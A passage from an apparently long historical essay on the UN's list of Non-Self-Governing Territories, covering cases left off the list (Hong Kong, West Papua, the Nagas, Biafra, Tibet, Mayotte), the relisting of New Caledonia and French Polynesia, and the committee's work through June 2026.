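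The Assembly never voted separately on Hong Kong or Macau. On 2 November, in resolution 2908 (XXVII), it approved the committee's whole annual report, which included the removals, by 99 votes to 5, with 23 abstentions. Britain voted against, but it usually opposed these resolutions, and this one also contained strong language on South Africa and military bases. Its delegates took no part in the debate and did not explain their vote. The British government wanted to avoid a public dispute with China and thought that inviting one every year would do lasting damage. United Nations records show that on 14 December Britain told the Secretary-General that "no useful purpose would be served" by further reports on Hong Kong.

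Hong Kong had about four million inhabitants and Macau about a quarter of a million. Neither the committee nor the governments of Britain, Portugal and China asked them what they wanted. Hong Kong's people could hardly have objected through their own institutions, because the colony's legislature had no elected members.

China was right that Britain had acquired Hong Kong by force. China ceded Hong Kong Island in 1842 and the Kowloon peninsula in 1860 after losing wars, and in 1898 it leased the rest of the territory to Britain for 99 years. But the test in Chapter XI is whether the inhabitants govern themselves, regardless of how Britain acquired the territory, and a British governor ran Hong Kong in the same way before and after the vote.

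Spain made a similar claim to Gibraltar but left it on the list, so Gibraltarians could keep contradicting Spain at the UN every year. The people of Hong Kong had already lost that chance when they most needed it, while Britain and China were negotiating the territory's transfer between 1982 and 1984. The transfer took place in 1997, and Macau's followed in 1999.

China would probably never have accepted an independent Hong Kong, and a place on the list would probably not have protected one, just as listing Goa had not stopped India from taking it by force a year later. That is the practical case for removal. But the people of Hong Kong might have wanted to negotiate other things, such as an elected government before the transfer, and listing would have given them somewhere to say so.

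Spain transferred Ifni, its enclave on the Moroccan coast, in much the same way. The Special Committee had asked Spain to arrange the handover of powers with Morocco. Spain gave up the territory on 30 June 1969 without a referendum, and the Assembly took note of the transfer.

### West Papua

The Dutch had governed West Papua, the western half of New Guinea, as part of their East Indies. They kept it when Indonesia became independent in 1949 and reported on it to the UN as a separate territory. Indonesia claimed all of the former colony. The Dutch answered that the Papuans were a distinct people, and in 1961 they set up a partly elected council to prepare for self-government.

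Indonesia began landing troops. The United States feared that a war would push Indonesia towards the Soviet Union and pressed the Dutch to give way. Under the New York Agreement of 15 August 1962, which no Papuan signed, a temporary UN administration took over that October and handed the territory to Indonesia on 1 May 1963. In return, Indonesia promised that the Papuans would decide by the end of 1969 whether to stay part of Indonesia. All adults were to be eligible to take part, "in accordance with international practice".

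The Dutch stopped reporting on West Papua when they left, and the Special Committee omitted the territory from its 1963 list, six years before the people there were due to choose their political status. The only outside check on that choice was a small UN mission.

In July and August 1969, just over 1,000 representatives, selected under Indonesian control from a population of about 800,000, declared unanimously for Indonesia without a secret ballot. The Secretary-General's representative, Fernando Ortiz Sanz of Bolivia, expressed reservations about political freedoms in the territory. He concluded that an act of free choice had taken place "in accordance with Indonesian practice", although the agreement had set a different standard.

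### What "takes note" meant

The Assembly took up the result in November 1969. Six states, including both Indonesia and the Netherlands, proposed that it take note of the Secretary-General's report. Ghana wanted to give the Papuans another chance to choose by the end of 1975, and asked for a day's delay for consultations. The UN's own account of its practice, which Mauritius included in its arbitration papers, gives the votes:

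| Question | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjourn until the next day | 30 | 42 | 42 | Rejected |
| Vote on the amendments separately | 31 | 58 | 24 | Rejected |
| Adopt the amendments | 15 | 60 | 39 | Rejected |
| Keep the words "takes note" of the report | 80 | 6 | 14 | Kept |
| Adopt resolution 2504 (XXIV) | 84 | 0 | 30 | Adopted |

India's delegate said that the resolution did not ask members to approve the report, although in UN practice some had come to read "takes note" as indirect approval. This ambiguity made the text easier to support, because a government with doubts could say that it had approved nothing, while Indonesia could say that the UN had accepted the result.

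He also said that West Papua was already an integral part of Indonesia, so that this was not self-determination in the normal sense and the Assembly should not question the method. This argument contradicts the 1962 agreement, because Indonesia would have had no reason to promise the territory's people a choice if its status had already been final.

The best argument for Indonesia's claim to West Papua is that Indonesia inherited the borders of the Dutch East Indies. That is a reason to treat West Papua as part of Indonesia from 1949 without any vote, but it does not show that the 1969 vote was free.

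East Timor, on the list since 1960, shows how being listed could help a people against the same government. Indonesia invaded in 1975 and annexed the territory the next year, but the Assembly refused to accept the annexation and kept East Timor on the list. Its people eventually got their vote in 1999. Being on the list meant that the Timorese did not first have to persuade the UN that they had a claim, though Portugal's diplomacy and the fall of President Suharto in 1998, among other things, also helped them.

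In September 2017 Benny Wenda, an exiled West Papuan independence leader, presented a petition that he said had 1.8 million signatures. Rafael Ramírez of Venezuela, who chaired the Special Committee, said that it could not accept the petition because its mandate covered only the 17 listed territories. He was strictly correct, but this meant that the Papuans could reach the committee only if a government first sponsored their listing, as Pacific governments had done for French Polynesia. No government has put such a resolution on West Papua to a vote, and Indonesia is a member of the committee.

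### The Nagas and Biafra

Once a colony became independent, Chapter XI no longer applied to the peoples inside it, and the UN treated the new state's internal divisions as a domestic matter.

The Nagas are hill peoples who live on both sides of the India-Myanmar border. Naga leaders declared independence on 14 August 1947, the day before India became independent. In 1951 they organised a vote and announced that 99 per cent had chosen independence, though no outsider checked the count. India considered the Nagas its citizens. It sent in the army in the 1950s and created a state of Nagaland within India in 1963.

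In *States-in-Waiting* (2024), the historian Lydia Walker studies nationalists whose claims the UN would not hear, and the private advocates they had to rely on. One of these advocates was Michael Scott, an Anglican priest. In 1949 he spoke to the Fourth Committee for the Herero people of South West Africa, whom South Africa had prevented from attending. In 1960 he helped the Naga leader Angami Zapu Phizo reach London, but he could not get the Nagas a hearing at the UN.

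Scott made much the same complaint on behalf of the Herero and the Nagas, that each had come under another people's rule without its consent. Most UN members opposed the government of the former mandate where the Herero lived, but the Nagas lived in India, which led much of that opposition and provided the Special Committee's first chairman. Walker shows that the governments and activists who had helped other nationalists were often unwilling to help those who challenged a new state.

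Biafra, the Eastern Region of Nigeria, had far more people and much more support. It had more than twelve million inhabitants when it declared independence on 30 May 1967. The year before, mobs and soldiers in northern Nigeria had killed thousands of Igbo, the region's largest group, and more than a million had fled to the east. Nigeria fought to restore its borders and blockaded Biafra. By the time Biafra surrendered in January 1970, between half a million and three million people had died, mostly of hunger and disease.

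Tanzania, Zambia, Gabon, Ivory Coast and Haiti recognised Biafra. The Organization of African Unity backed Nigeria, and the UN General Assembly never put the question on its agenda. In January 1970, Secretary-General U Thant said that the UN had never accepted "the principle of secession of a part of its Member State" and he did not believe it ever would.

Tanzania changed its view of territorial integrity in the 1960s. In 1965 its delegate demanded that Britain keep Mauritius whole. In 1968 President Julius Nyerere recognised Biafra, arguing that unity depends on consent and that a state which fails to protect a people cannot demand that people's loyalty. The two positions are compatible if borders exist to protect the people inside them. Few African governments followed him, because his test would have let outsiders judge how they treated their own minorities.

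The Nagas said that they had never joined India, while the Biafrans had belonged to Nigeria and wanted to leave it. This difference should have mattered legally, but the UN heard neither claim, even though the Nagas had held an unofficial vote and five states had recognized Biafra during a catastrophic war.

### Tibet and Mayotte

The Assembly sometimes took a position on a people without listing its territory. In 1950 China's army entered Tibet, which had governed itself for almost four decades. In 1959 the army put down an uprising, and the Dalai Lama fled to India. On 20 December 1961 the Assembly voted 56 to 11, with 29 abstentions, to call for an end to practices that deprived Tibetans of their fundamental rights and freedoms, "including their right to self-determination".

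The Assembly had created the Special Committee less than four weeks earlier, but it did not refer Tibet to the committee or ask anyone to report. This was partly because Tibet borders the rest of China. Many Tibetans also saw their country as an occupied state, like the Baltic republics, rather than a colony. There was little chance of enforcing the resolution in any case, because Beijing did not yet hold China's seat. The Assembly adopted its last resolution on Tibet in 1965, before Beijing took the seat in 1971.

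Mayotte is one of the four main islands of the Comoros, which was a French colony between Mozambique and Madagascar. In December 1974 about 95 per cent of voters in the colony as a whole chose independence, but almost two-thirds of those on Mayotte voted against it. The result therefore depended on whether the Comorians were one people or several. France first treated the vote as a single one, then decided that each island should be able to choose. The Comoros declared independence in July 1975, and the UN admitted them that November as a state of four islands. In February 1976 more than 99 per cent of voters on Mayotte chose to stay with France.

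Mayotte left the list in 1975 with the rest of the colony of the Comoros. In October 1976 the Assembly declared France's referendums in Mayotte null and void, by 102 votes to 1, with 28 abstentions. It continued to pass resolutions supporting the Comoros until 1994. In a further referendum in 2009, Mayotte's people chose for it to become a French department, and it became one in 2011.

The Ellice Islanders voted in the same year, 1974, to separate from the neighbour with which they shared a colony, and the Assembly accepted their decision. They wanted independence and everyone involved agreed, whereas the people of Mayotte wanted to stay with the colonial power against the wishes of the new state. The Assembly had good reason to suspect a colonial power that kept part of a colony. But Mayotte's people have voted three times over 35 years, which makes it difficult to attribute the result to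 French pressure alone, and the Assembly's position gives them no way to stay French.

### The case for leaving them out

Governments have defended these omissions mainly by arguing that reopening borders leads to war, that a new state should keep the borders of the colony it replaces, and that every division creates new minorities with their own claims.

In July 1964 the leaders of the Organization of African Unity pledged to respect the borders that existed at independence. Somalia and Morocco, which both claimed land from their neighbours, did not accept this rule. In 1986 a chamber of the International Court of Justice explained, in a case between Burkina Faso and Mali, that the rule was meant to prevent "fratricidal struggles" over frontiers. It has had some success, as African states have fought few wars to take territory from each other, although most of their borders cut across older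 communities.

The Assembly followed the same rule when it tried to keep colonies whole at independence. In 1966, for example, it obtained Britain's assurance that the new state in South Arabia would include the whole territory, according to the UN's account of its practice. But a neighbour's claim to a colony, like Spain's to Gibraltar, can override an inherited border, as China's did in Hong Kong.

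| Case | What inherited borders supported | What happened | Vote by the inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chagos | Part of Mauritius | Britain kept it | None |
| Hong Kong and Macau | Two separate colonies with their own right to choose | China obtained both | None |
| West Papua | Part of Indonesia | Indonesia obtained it | About 1,000 selected representatives in 1969 |
| Nagas | Part of India, with some in Myanmar | They stayed there | Unofficial vote in 1951 |
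| Biafra | Part of Nigeria | Nigeria kept it | None |
| Tibet | No colonial border to inherit | China kept it | None |
| Mayotte | Part of the Comoros | France kept it | 1974, 1976 and 2009 |

The rule fits West Papua, the Nagas and Biafra, but not Chagos, Hong Kong, Macau or Mayotte. In each of those four cases, the state that benefited is a permanent member of the Security Council. The Assembly applied the rule more consistently than Britain or France did, since it opposed Britain over Chagos and France over Mayotte, but it set the rule aside for Hong Kong and Macau.

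The argument that these refusals kept the peace is weaker than it first appears. Refusing to hear the Biafrans did not prevent one of the worst wars of the period, and armed conflict in West Papua and the Naga hills continued for decades. Recognition might have made matters worse by encouraging other regions to fight. But the refusals also gave peoples a reason to fight, because those denied a hearing might still gain independence through war. East Pakistan broke away from Pakistan in 1971 with the help of the Indian army, less than two years after U Thant's statement on secession, and joined the UN as Bangladesh in 1974.

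Biafra is the best evidence for the fear of endless division. Roughly a third of the Eastern Region's people were not Igbo, and many of them did not want to live in an Igbo-dominated state. Biafra's leaders claimed the whole region anyway, so independence would have recreated the problem in a smaller state. They rejected Nigeria's borders but relied on the region's borders, also drawn by the British, to justify including these minorities.

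This is a strong argument against giving every people an automatic right to secede, but a much weaker one against hearing them, since a hearing gives a people neither territory nor a state. Governments still had some reason to fear hearings, because most territories that got one eventually left their rulers. But the arguments about peace and borders concern what a people should be allowed to do, and in these cases governments used them to decide whether a people could be heard at all.

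UN human rights bodies long followed the same limits. In the 1970s the Commission on Human Rights ordered a study of how far states had carried out the UN's resolutions on self-determination. The study, *The Right to Self-Determination* (Gros Espiell 1980), covered only peoples "under colonial and alien domination", as its mandate required. Newer bodies are open to a wider range of claimants. The Chagossians have taken their complaint to the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which can study a problem and advise governments but cannot put a territory on the list.

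## How New Caledonia and French Polynesia got back on the list, 1986 to 2026

New Caledonia and French Polynesia, both French possessions in the South Pacific, are the only territories that the General Assembly has put back on the list since the early 1970s. France stopped reporting on them in 1947 without asking the Assembly or the inhabitants.

### The Kanaks and their neighbours

France annexed New Caledonia in 1853. Its indigenous people, the Kanaks, are Melanesians, like most people in nearby Vanuatu, Solomon Islands and Papua New Guinea. By the 1980s immigration had made the Kanaks a minority, though they were still the largest community. In 1984 the main independence parties formed the FLNKS (Kanak and Socialist National Liberation Front). Armed conflict between its supporters, French forces and opponents of independence lasted until 1988.

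The South Pacific Forum, a group of 13 countries that included Australia and New Zealand, had kept New Caledonia on its agenda for six years but preferred to talk to France. Its members had some reason for hope, because in July 1983 a round table in France issued a communiqué recognising that the Kanaks had "an active and innate right to independence", and a later French government gave the territory more control of its affairs. In 1986 a new government in Paris abolished those reforms without consulting the territory. The Forum called this "a significant backward step", and that August it decided to ask the UN to relist New Caledonia.

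In September the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 101 members outside the main Cold War alliances, backed the request and admitted the FLNKS as an observer. According to *Hijacking decolonisation* (Maclellan 2013), Australia and New Zealand were also motivated by fear that the Kanak movement would become more radical and that the Soviet Union would gain influence in the region.

### The vote of December 1986

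France planned to hold a referendum in New Caledonia by the summer of 1987 and wanted the Assembly to wait. The Special Committee had already postponed the matter until 1987, unless the Assembly instructed otherwise. New Zealand's delegate, McDowell, said that if the Assembly waited, the committee could only recommend relisting in 1987, the Assembly would decide late that year, and the committee would start work on the substance in 1988, after the referendum. Solomon Islands' delegate, Saemala, added that France had always regarded the committee as unconstitutional and was now asking everyone to wait for it.

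The speeches are in the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Ninety-Second Meeting* (1986). The Forum's members based their case on the principles of 1960. New Caledonia was about 20,000 kilometres from France and culturally distinct from it, so the remaining question was whether France held it in a subordinate position. As evidence that it did, McDowell cited the reforms that Paris had just abolished, which showed that the territory's institutions kept their powers only as long as Paris allowed. Ghana's delegate, Gbeho, pointed out that the Assembly required reports on a territory until it decided that the territory governed itself, and that it had never decided this about New Caledonia.

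France's ambassador, de Kémoularia, replied that New Caledonians had the same rights as other French citizens, managed their own affairs and could choose independence in the referendum. He said supporters of independence lacked only the right to impose their view on the majority. That was a serious argument against independence without a majority, but it did not show that the territory already governed itself. Vanuatu's delegate, Van Lierop, asked why France was holding a referendum at all if New Caledonia was part of France.

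France lobbied hard against the text. Van Lierop said France had contacted every government, reminded some of their economic weaknesses and pressured others in ways that amounted to threats. He was not a neutral witness, but Fiji's delegate also complained of "enormous and far from subtle pressures". Saemala said several countries had told his government that their ties with neighbours or trading partners had to come first.

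On 2 December 1986 the Assembly adopted resolution 41/41 A by 89 votes to 24, with 34 abstentions. It declared that France was obliged to report on New Caledonia, affirmed the people's right to "self-determination and independence", and asked the Special Committee to take up the territory at its next session (UN General Assembly, *Implementation of the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries*, 1986).

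Nine of the 24 votes against came from African states that France had once ruled. They included Djibouti and the Comoros, which the Assembly had itself listed after France stopped reporting on them. Seven of France's eleven partners in the European Community also voted against, and the other four abstained, as did the United States. Cape Verde voted in favour but regretted that one of the sponsors, meaning Indonesia, was illegally occupying East Timor.

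### Oscar Temaru's long campaign

French Polynesia consists of five archipelagos, and about two-thirds of its people live on Tahiti. Oscar Temaru, the leader of the territory's main independence party, first lobbied at the UN in 1978. Maclellan records that Temaru won support from Pacific churches and anti-nuclear groups in the following decades, but little from neighbouring Polynesian governments.

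Temaru's best chance to get French Polynesia relisted came after he first won the territory's presidency in 2004. He held the office on and off for the next nine years, with unstable majorities. In June 2011 his ministers called for relisting, and in August the territory's assembly did the same, with 30 of its 57 members in favour. Temaru held back during the 2012 French presidential election to avoid embarrassing François Hollande, whose Socialist Party had signed an agreement with Temaru's party recognising the right to self-determination. Once elected, Hollande opposed the relisting.

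Australia and New Zealand had also changed sides. French nuclear testing in the Pacific had ended in 1996 and the Cold War was over, so they had less reason to oppose France. In 2012 Richard Marles, who was responsible for Pacific island affairs in the Australian government, told Maclellan, "We absolutely take our lead from France on this." The Pacific Islands Forum, formerly the South Pacific Forum, supported only the principle of self-determination and a dialogue with France. French Polynesia's legal case was much the same as New Caledonia's in 1986, which McDowell had called irrefutable at the time.

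Three of the smaller Pacific states, Solomon Islands, Nauru and Tuvalu, went ahead without them and submitted a draft resolution on 7 February 2013 to return French Polynesia to the list. Vanuatu, Samoa and Timor-Leste later supported it. Nauru and Tuvalu had about 10,000 inhabitants each, while French Polynesia had roughly 270,000. France's ambassador, Gérard Araud, tried for weeks to delay a decision until after the territory's elections.

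### Relisted on a president's last day

Temaru lost those elections on 5 May. His coalition won 29 per cent of the vote, while the party of Gaston Flosse, a long-standing opponent of independence, won 45 per cent and two-thirds of the seats. In *Political Reviews*, Kupferman, Marsh and colleagues attribute the defeat largely to a poor economy and a government that offered few other policies. On 16 May the new assembly called on UN members to stop the resolution.

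The General Assembly adopted resolution 67/265 the next morning, 17 May 2013, hours before Flosse became president and with Temaru in New York as the territory's outgoing leader. Some accounts wrongly give the date as 18 May. The UN General Assembly's official voting record, *Self-determination of French Polynesia* (2013), lists the resolution as "adopted without vote". In the resolution, the Assembly recognised that French Polynesia "remains" a Non-Self-Governing Territory, as though it had never stopped being one, and declared that France was obliged to report on it.

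Several states objected to the decision, although it was adopted without a vote. France boycotted the meeting, a step that the Lowy Institute's *In UN, dark shades of France's Pacific past* (2013) called unusual. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts on Items Ranging from Self-Determination to Peace* (2013) records that Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States dissociated themselves from the decision, while Mexico expressed reservations. As in the 1950s, Britain denied that the Assembly could decide whether a state had to report. Any of these states could have asked for a recorded vote, but none did, probably because they expected to lose.

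The American delegate objected that French Polynesians had made clear, through their elected representatives, that they did not support the resolution. This was the best argument for delay, because parties opposed to relisting had just won about 70 per cent of the vote and the Assembly could have heard the new government with little difficulty. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported Temaru's reply that France had not consulted anyone when it withdrew the territory in 1947. That was true, but it did not strengthen his own mandate.

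The case for relisting did not depend on the election, because Chapter XI applies whether or not a people wants independence. Gibraltar and Bermuda are on the list although their voters have rejected leaving Britain. Relisting also left French Polynesians free to stay French. But the objection does show that relisting depended heavily on which local party a group of friendly governments chose to support.

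### Campaigns that have not succeeded

The two successful campaigns had four advantages. France itself had put both territories on the first list, so their supporters could present relisting as correcting an omission. The Assembly had never approved either removal, so it did not have to reverse its own decision. In each case, an organised movement had pressed the claim for years, and member states were willing to submit a resolution and accept the diplomatic consequences.

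Other campaigns have had some of these advantages:

| Territory | On the first list? | Did the Assembly accept its removal? | Movement | States that brought a resolution to a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Caledonia | Yes | No | FLNKS, with strong Kanak support | Fiji and 30 others |
| French Polynesia | Yes | No | Temaru's party, in government until 2013 | Solomon Islands, Nauru and Tuvalu |
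| Martinique | Yes | No | Independence parties, which have led the regional government | None |
| Bonaire | Yes, as part of the Dutch colony of Curaçao | Yes, in 1955 | A small local campaign | None |
| Hawaii | Yes | Yes, in 1959 | Several groups with different aims | None |
| Corsica | No | Does not apply | Nationalist parties, most of which seek autonomy | None |

Martinique is the most useful comparison because it appears to have everything New Caledonia had except a sponsor. France stopped reporting on both in the same year, and Alfred Marie-Jeanne, a supporter of independence, led Martinique's government for many years. But Martinique is a fully integrated department, and about 79 per cent of its voters rejected greater autonomy in 2010. It is therefore hard to tell whether Martinique lacks a sponsor because its case is weaker or because no group of neighbours has taken it up as the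 Melanesian states took up New Caledonia's.

Bonaire is a Caribbean island that became a special municipality of the Netherlands in 2010, when the Netherlands Antilles broke up. In 2015 about two-thirds of voters in a referendum rejected the new arrangement. Campaigners argue that the island now has less self-government than the Antilles had when the Assembly accepted that the Netherlands would stop reporting on them. Their argument is a good one, since the status the Assembly approved no longer exists, but they have not found a government willing to put it to a vote.

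**Hawaii** faces US opposition as well as the Assembly's 1959 decision. Its activists also disagree about whether to seek relisting. Some want Hawaii back on the list, while others, such as the political scientist Keanu Sai, regard it as an independent kingdom under American occupation. In their view, relisting would be a mistake because it would treat an existing state as a colony.

**Corsica** would be the hardest case. It is an island with its own language, so it might pass the test of separation and distinctness, but it has belonged to France since 1768 and nobody in 1945 called it a colony. Listing it would invite claims from other European islands and regions. In June 2026, during the Special Committee's debate on New Caledonia, a Breton petitioner asked the committee to list all the lands that France had illegally annexed since 1532, the year it absorbed Brittany. The chair asked petitioners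 to keep to the territory under discussion.

Other Assembly members also consider the precedent a relisting might set. In 2013 Indonesia's delegate said that French Polynesia's relisting was based solely on the territory's history and should not guide other cases. Maclellan connects this statement to West Papua, whose petition the committee's chairman refused in 2017.

### Azerbaijan as a sponsor

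Azerbaijan has supported several movements in French territories since 2023. In July of that year, participants at a conference in its capital, Baku, set up the Baku Initiative Group. The group has brought together independence activists from Martinique, Guadeloupe, French Guiana, New Caledonia, French Polynesia and Corsica, and it organises conferences and publicity against French colonialism.

French officials say that Azerbaijan is using these movements to punish France for supporting Armenia, Azerbaijan's rival. The timing supports this claim, since relations between France and Azerbaijan worsened after Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenia, and France agreed to sell Armenia weapons in 2023. Azerbaijan has also opposed self-determination at home. It always maintained that its territorial integrity overrode the claim of the Armenians in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside its borders. In September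 2023 it retook the region by force, and nearly all of the roughly 100,000 Armenians there fled.

In May 2024 the French interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, accused Azerbaijan of interfering in New Caledonia, and a French government agency reported that online accounts linked to Azerbaijan had spread false images blaming the police for killing protesters. Azerbaijan denied interfering. Even if France is right, the Kanak movement is decades older than the Baku group, so Azerbaijan could at most have worsened an existing conflict.

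Azerbaijan supports the movements out of self-interest, as Indonesia did when it supported the Kanaks in 1986. When the movements accept this support, France can present a local demand as a foreign operation. The support has also not led to a vote on a resolution in the General Assembly, which the movements cannot bring about themselves.

### What relisting changed in New Caledonia

The relisting of New Caledonia was meant to give the UN a part in the 1987 referendum, but it did not. France expelled Australia's consul-general from Nouméa, the capital, in January 1987 and held the referendum in September without the UN. The FLNKS boycotted it, and 98 per cent of those who voted chose to stay with France. In April 1988 Kanak militants killed four gendarmes and took others hostage on the island of Ouvéa. French forces stormed the cave where the hostages were held, killing 19 Kanaks and losing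 two of their own men.

Within weeks, a new French prime minister, Michel Rocard, brought the FLNKS and its opponents together, and they agreed to put off a vote on independence for ten years. In 1998 they replaced the planned vote with the Nouméa Accord, under which France permanently transferred powers to the territory and promised up to three referendums on full sovereignty.

The list did little to bring about these agreements. The deaths on Ouvéa and the change of government in Paris explain their timing much better. According to the Lowy Institute, France refused to cooperate with the Special Committee until 2004. But the Nouméa Accord provides for France to inform the UN of the territory's progress towards emancipation, and it is hard to imagine that provision if New Caledonia had not been relisted.

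The clearest gain since then has been France's cooperation. In 2010 the Special Committee held its regional seminar in Nouméa at the invitation of the French and New Caledonian governments, and it later sent visiting missions. UN experts also followed the revision of the electoral rolls. New Caledonia's pro-French parties also came to accept the listing. Kupferman and colleagues quote Harold Martin, a pro-French president of New Caledonia's government, as saying in 2012 that "being on the list is an advantage".

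UN attention did not produce a result that everyone in New Caledonia accepted. Voters there rejected independence with 57 per cent of the vote in 2018 and 53 per cent in 2020. The FLNKS asked France to postpone the third referendum, in December 2021, because Kanak communities were mourning after a wave of Covid-19. France went ahead, most Kanaks stayed away, and turnout was 44 per cent. Of those who voted, 96 per cent rejected independence. In May 2024 a French bill to widen the electorate for provincial elections set off unrest in which 14 people died. The bill was part of a long dispute over who may vote in the two territories. New Caledonia had been back on the list for more than 37 years, but the UN had no power to stop the bill or the violence.

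### New Caledonia before the committee in June 2026

In 1986 France denied that New Caledonia was a Non-Self-Governing Territory. Forty years later its ambassador told the Special Committee (United Nations, 2026) that the territory was undergoing decolonization, that UN observers were there to follow the latest revision of the electoral roll, and that France was ready to receive a visiting mission. He also described the Bougival agreement of July 2025, which would have created a State of New Caledonia within France, with its own nationality alongside the French one. In April 2026 the National Assembly in Paris declined to take up the constitutional change that the agreement required. The ambassador said that talks would resume after the provincial elections of 28 June.

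Petitioners gave a much harsher account. A speaker for a group that documents the violence of 2024 asked the committee to find that the 2021 referendum had not allowed Kanaks to express their will freely, and to call for an independent investigation of the deaths. The representative of the Customary Senate, a body of Kanak traditional leaders, wanted the International Court of Justice to give an opinion on France's obligations under the Nouméa Accord. Fiji, speaking for the Melanesian states, insisted that New Caledonia stay on the list.

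Several speakers cited criticism of France by UN human rights committees, which supervise treaties that France has ratified and can criticise it whether or not a territory is listed. French investigating judges, not the UN, dismissed the case against 14 Kanak activists that June. Listing allowed the petitioners to present the committees' findings to other governments every year, and it gave France a reason to attend and answer.

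### What relisting changed in French Polynesia

The list has contributed almost nothing to French Polynesia's place in its region. *The Crowded and Complex Pacific* records that the Pacific Islands Forum gave French Polynesia observer status in 2004, nine years before the relisting. French Polynesia and New Caledonia both became full members in 2016, although neither was independent (Maclellan 2016, *France and the Forum*). Nickel is a much likelier explanation for New Caledonia's stronger economy than its place on the list, which Temaru's coalition argued might be the cause during the 2013 campaign.

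For at least ten years after the resolution, France sent no reports on the territory. It did not speak in the Fourth Committee's debates on French Polynesia until October 2023, after Temaru's party had returned to power. Flosse called the relisting an act of interference. He asked France for an early referendum, expecting voters to reject independence, but France did not hold one.

French Polynesia's relisting brought UN attention to the 193 nuclear tests France carried out there between 1966 and 1996, while the territory was off the list. In December 2013 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on the tests' effects on health and the environment, and petitioners have raised the subject regularly since. An earlier relisting would have given Polynesians a place to object, but it would probably not have stopped the tests. The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall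 Islands in the 1940s and 1950s even though they were a trust territory under much stricter UN supervision.

In June 2015 Richard Tuheiava, a member of French Polynesia's assembly, also disputed France's control of the territory's minerals before the Special Committee. His statement, *French control of Polynesia mineral resources violates international law* (Tuheiava, 2015), did not change French law. In June 2026 France's representative told the committee that French Polynesia had broad autonomy, including authority over its economy, health and education. He or she added that France spent about €2 billion a year there, roughly 30 per cent of the territory's output. A petitioner, Mareva Kitalong, answered that the territory still lacked legislative sovereignty. According to the United Nations, she called on France to "finally open dialogue on decolonization", which the General Assembly had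 first requested in 2013.

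## A list that hardly changes and a committee under attack, 2002 to 2026

French Polynesia's return in 2013 is the only change to the list since East Timor left it in May 2002. The General Assembly could remove East Timor without opposition because Indonesia had by then accepted its independence, as had Portugal, which the UN still treated as the administering power. In the UN's ballot of August 1999, 78.5 per cent of voters had rejected autonomy within Indonesia. Militias backed by the Indonesian army killed more than a thousand people that year, an Australian-led force restored order, and the UN governed the territory until independence.

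Few of the remaining 17 territories could leave the list in a similar way. Voters in most of the small islands have shown little interest in independence, and their governing states rarely offer free association or integration on the UN's terms. British governments have refused free association as the UN defines it, because Britain would remain responsible for a territory that wrote its own constitution. Britain does not offer its territories seats in Parliament either, so Bermudians who dislike the present arrangement but do not want independence have no other option to vote for.

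### Tokelau's two votes

New Zealand did offer free association to Tokelau, three atolls north of Samoa with about 1,500 inhabitants. Under a draft treaty, Tokelauans would have governed themselves and kept New Zealand citizenship and financial support. Tokelau's parliament, the General Fono, decided that the change needed two-thirds of the valid votes. Tokelau held two referendums, and UN observers watched both.

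| | February 2006 | October 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| For free association | 349 | 446 |
| Against | 232 | 246 |
| Share in favour | 60.1% | 64.5% |
| Votes needed | 388 | 462 |
| Short by | 39 | 16 |

The Fono set the two-thirds threshold, which Resolution 1541 does not require. Under a simple-majority rule, Tokelau would almost certainly have left the list in 2006. The Fono had reason to be cautious, since a narrow win on a permanent question could split three villages where everyone knows everyone. But its rule also let a minority twice keep the whole population in a status that the UN regards as incomplete self-government. Tokelauans living in New Zealand, who outnumber those on the atolls, had no vote.

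Tokelau has not voted on its status since. In June 2026 Fiji, which drafts the Special Committee's yearly text on the territory, told the committee that it had made mostly technical updates. Tokelau's leader was absent because of a meeting on the territory's institutions, so Fiji had consulted New Zealand's representative instead and put off substantive changes until it could talk to Tokelauans. Fiji's delegate also said that Tokelau's people had "continuously strived for independence", according to a United Nations transcript (2026). This description is odd, because Tokelauans have never voted on independence and twice fell short of the majority needed for free association with New Zealand, a more limited change.

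### American Samoa's leaders ask to leave

American Samoa has about 50,000 people and has been under American rule since 1900. Its elected leaders have asked the UN to take it off the list, saying that the islanders value their link with the United States and do not think of themselves as a colony.

The territory elects its own governor and legislature, but the US Secretary of the Interior has final authority over it, and Congress must approve changes to its constitution. People born there are American nationals, not citizens. They cannot vote for president, and their delegate in the House of Representatives cannot vote on the final passage of bills. This arrangement is neither integration on equal terms nor an association that the islanders could end by themselves.

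Full equality might not suit American Samoans. Most land in American Samoa belongs to extended families, and local law allows its sale only to people of Samoan ancestry. Many leaders fear that American courts would strike down these rules if the Constitution applied in full, so the territory's government has opposed lawsuits seeking automatic citizenship. A people may reasonably prefer an unequal arrangement that protects its land, but the criteria of 1960 do not account for that preference.

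The Assembly's 1970 declaration allows any political status that a people freely chooses. But American Samoans have not had a referendum in which they could choose their present status over real alternatives. Without one, the Assembly would have to take their leaders' word for what they want, much as it took France's word in 1947.

### Is the list out of date, or do the governing states block it?

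Critics of the list point to cases like these, in which the UN goes on examining territories whose people seem content. They can also point to how the committee works. At the June 2026 meeting, the chair had to wait for enough members to arrive before she could start. The committee then adopted its texts on American Samoa, Anguilla, Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, French Polynesia, Guam and Montserrat one after another, without any member asking to speak on them.

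Some of the committee's supporters are impatient too. At the opening of the committee's 2026 session, Venezuela's delegate said that nobody could expect different results from "a 'business as usual' approach", and Indonesia's delegate called for meaningful results. Ecuador announced that it intended to leave the committee. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Inclusive Dialogue, Youth Leadership, Urgent Climate Action* (2026) records these statements.

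The committee's defenders blame the administering powers, and Guam is one of their better examples. Its government planned a vote on independence, free association or statehood, open only to people who became American citizens under a 1950 law and to their descendants. Most of them are Chamorros, the island's indigenous people. A resident who did not qualify sued, and in 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the restriction amounted to a racial test for voting, which the US Constitution forbids.

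The court was protecting a serious principle, but its ruling also means that people who settled on Guam under American rule must have a say in whether that rule continues. Critics see this as the governing state choosing the electorate. Guam could still hold a vote of all residents but has not, so the delay comes partly from Washington and partly from a disagreement over who Guam's people are.

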